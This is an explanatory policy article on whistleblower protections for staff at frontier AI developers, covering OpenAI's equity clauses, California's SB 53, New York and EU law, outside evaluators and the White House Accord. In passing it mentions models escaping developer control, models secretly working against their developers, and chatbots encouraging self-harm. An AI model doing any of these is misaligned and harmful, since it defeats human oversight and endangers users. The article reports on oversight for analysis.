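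Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who resigned that April, refused. The equity he was risking was most of what his family owned, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts its value at nearly $2 million.

The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in the papers, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He could have signed them without reading the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his stake. OpenAI also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to criticise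 them.

That summer Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses so that employees could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Even if OpenAI never enforced the old terms, they did damage, because signers could not mention the agreement and so outsiders could not tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had promised not to voice any.

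Anthropic had also used such terms in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising a safety concern. Anthropic put a similar promise in the October 2024 version of its scaling policy.

Former employees of both companies can now call their old employer reckless, but they usually cannot publish the test results that would prove it, because they are still bound by confidentiality. Current employees also lose their unvested equity if the company dismisses them.

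### A right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four promises:

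- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned.
- It will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
- It will let them raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

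Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the field needed some kind of whistleblower protection but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that a leading developer's secrets can be dangerous in themselves, and that the letter would let safety staff disclose them whenever they judged it right. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later go public.

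The letter asked for somewhat less than that, since its signers accepted that people should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. But the employee would still decide whether the process was adequate and whether it had failed. Someone who has just lost an argument is badly placed to judge that, because having a concern carefully investigated and rejected can feel just like having it ignored.

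It also seems right to weigh Achiam's worry about meetings against the alternative, in which safety staff attend every meeting but can tell nobody what they heard. Both sides could probably accept a listener who understands the technical details, has to keep them secret and does not work for the company. Hardly anyone fitted that description in 2024, but regulators and outside assessors have since come closer.

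OpenAI has largely kept the first of the four promises. It also has an anonymous hotline, but reports go to its own Compliance team and not to anyone outside the company. No large developer appears to have agreed to let staff publish confidential information.

### Whom California protects

SB 53, in force since January 2026, added a section to California's Labor Code on whistleblowers at companies that train the most advanced models. How far it protects employees depends on their jobs. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report a violation of SB 53's requirements. Reports of a catastrophic risk are protected even if no law has been broken, but only when they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

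The Institute considers that definition ambiguous. It surely includes a researcher who tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon. It probably excludes Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining when he decided that Anthropic was gambling with people's lives. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices strange traffic might or might not be covered. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy had supported an early draft partly for its broad protections, but she complained in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had narrowed them to certain people in certain parts of a company.

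The danger must also meet a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists two further conditions. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must cause it in one of the listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

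These conditions produce odd results. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of helping to kill 1,000 people in a single attack, and another is almost certain to help kill 40. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first and about 40 for the second, but only a warning about the first could qualify, and only if a court considers a 1% chance "material". A warning about a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves would not qualify, because each death would be a separate incident.

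A real case shows the same gap. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Whoever is right, SB 53 would probably not have protected those objections as warnings of a catastrophe.

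Finally, a covered employee's protection depends on whom they tell. The text on FindLaw lists the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their own incident reports there. An employee who reported a danger that breaks no law only to that office could therefore be left unprotected.

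The law gives fairly strong protection to people who meet all these conditions. A company cannot enforce a contract that stops them from making the report. If it punishes them, the burden of proof favours the employee, as it does under California's main whistleblower law. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the law for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for bringing a claim.

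The largest developers must also run an anonymous channel for these concerns. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that they must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates and inform officers and directors quarterly. The quarterly updates do not go to any officer or director whom the report accuses. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for answering a safety concern and does not commit to telling the board, so on the gravest risks the law guarantees OpenAI's covered employees more than the policy does.

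### What the attorney general's lawsuit could change

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His office argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

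If testing a dangerous model carelessly is already illegal, then an employee of any AI developer in California who reports it is reporting a breach of the law. The state's general whistleblower statute covers employees in every kind of job and requires only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law. An engineer could cite the state's lawsuit as grounds for that belief, even before a court has ruled. OpenAI would no doubt dispute this, and the engineer's position becomes much weaker if Bonta loses.

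### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section, but workers in New York already have better protection than most. The state's Labor Law protects employees who report something they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. It sets no 50-casualty threshold and also covers former employees and many contractors. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

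Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard nationwide. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a company's technology, which was the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board. People who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages, and companies could not force them into private arbitration.

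Congress has not passed the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that the bill, introduced in May 2025, was pending in early November. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The defence bill also stalled when a vote to begin debating it failed 50–46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

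Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's protections. Introduced in the House in July, it would replace state safety laws for advanced AI with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive. If it did, but the companies' duties under SB 53 disappeared, employees could no longer report breaches of those duties.

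In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current and former workers, contractors and job applicants. If they suffer harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. Under the directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule is a breach even if it is not strictly unlawful. A researcher could therefore argue that a release complied with the wording of the AI Act but created the kind of danger the Act exists to prevent, though that argument is untested for AI.

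The European Commission's AI Office has also run an online reporting tool since November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously submit reports in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials. Someone in California can use the tool too, but European employment law would probably not prevent their dismissal.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR have desks, company laptops and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

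Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

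Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This is the most useful term for a dissenter, because an Anthropic researcher who thinks a risk report is too optimistic can raise the concern in person with someone able to check it. METR keeps the work separate from its other projects, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on something else cannot see it.

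The encouragement is still only company policy. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would protect people who do not want a manager to know they talked, though the interviews would be hard to keep secret in an open-plan office.

### Whom OpenAI's assessors may talk to

OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. The four organisations have narrower jobs than METR has at Anthropic:

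| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A broader study of monitoring still needs an agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
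| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and ask to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quoted, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its findings. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

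Staff cannot speak to Apollo freely, because OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

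The rule about confirming statements is easy to defend, because an engineer may misremember a test or know only half of the story, and a report that repeated the mistake would be unfair to the company. The rule about who may talk is much harder to justify, because the assessors have already promised to keep secrets and OpenAI can redact what they write. OpenAI could protect particular secrets by putting those subjects off limits for everyone, as Anthropic does with model architecture. Restricting people instead keeps out the employee whose concern no manager expected, and that employee may have the most to tell. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about their contact with outside assessors, few people are likely to volunteer to talk if the company must be notified first.

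thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An employee who believes managers skipped a required review could report it to all four and find that it was outside their assignments.

### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of checks. Companies will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to test it. An independent committee of directors will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

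The internal team could help dissenters. When two OpenAI employees complained about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, executives answered by talking about the release schedule. A team whose only job is to check the monitoring would have had to examine the complaint itself and could have reported to directors.

How well that works depends on details the Accord leaves to the companies. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari observed in *US AI accord*, although the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also contains no promise to protect staff who report problems to the team or the auditor. If the head of the internal team reports to the executive in charge of releases, employees may see little change.

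### One researcher, four conversations

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests AI models for biological risks and believes that a model their employer is about to release could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The company has followed its published safety rules and met its legal duties. The researcher tells a manager, then a regulator, then an outside assessor and finally a journalist.

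| Who hears the warning | Does the law protect this researcher? | A colleague in a job unrelated to safety? | Someone doing the same job in New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal agency | Yes | Probably not | Yes, normally after telling the employer |
| Outside assessor | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Journalist | No | No | No |

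The conversation with the manager is the safest, provided the researcher is specific. "I'm not comfortable with this release" might not count as disclosing a catastrophic risk. A short email that describes the virus, the test result and how many people could die is much more likely to count. If the colleague in an unrelated job sent the same email, they might have only company policy to rely on. Their best hope would be to find a breach of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so skipping a step in it may break the law.

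SB 53 also protects the report to the attorney general, even if the researcher has signed a confidentiality agreement. The protection is less certain if they hand over documents containing trade secrets. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who show such documents to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and the release they are reporting is legal. A researcher at Anthropic might have another route now that the company is publicly traded. If they reasonably believe it has misled investors about the danger, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

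The law probably does not protect a researcher who takes the concern to an outside assessor, because the assessor is neither a public authority nor a colleague. At Anthropic, the researcher could talk to METR with the company's encouragement. SecureBio has the right expertise but could not publish without permission. At OpenAI, none of the four assessors is studying biological weapons. If the researcher is not on Apollo's approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter in any depth.

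No American law discussed here protects the conversation with the journalist. Thanks partly to Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI could call the release reckless without losing equity they have already earned, but they could still lose their job, and revealing the test result could bring a lawsuit. The earlier reports to the manager and the attorney general would still be protected, but the company could now say it dismissed the researcher for the leak, and a court might believe it. A researcher in Dublin would have a better chance of protection, because the EU directive covers people who go public if the authorities have failed to act within about three months or if the danger is imminent. The researcher would still have to connect the danger to a breach of EU law.

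California could close most of these gaps without accepting the request that alarmed Achiam. It could extend SB 53's protection to every employee and contractor, and also cover disclosures to approved assessors who are bound to secrecy. The researcher could then tell someone outside the company about the virus without making it public.
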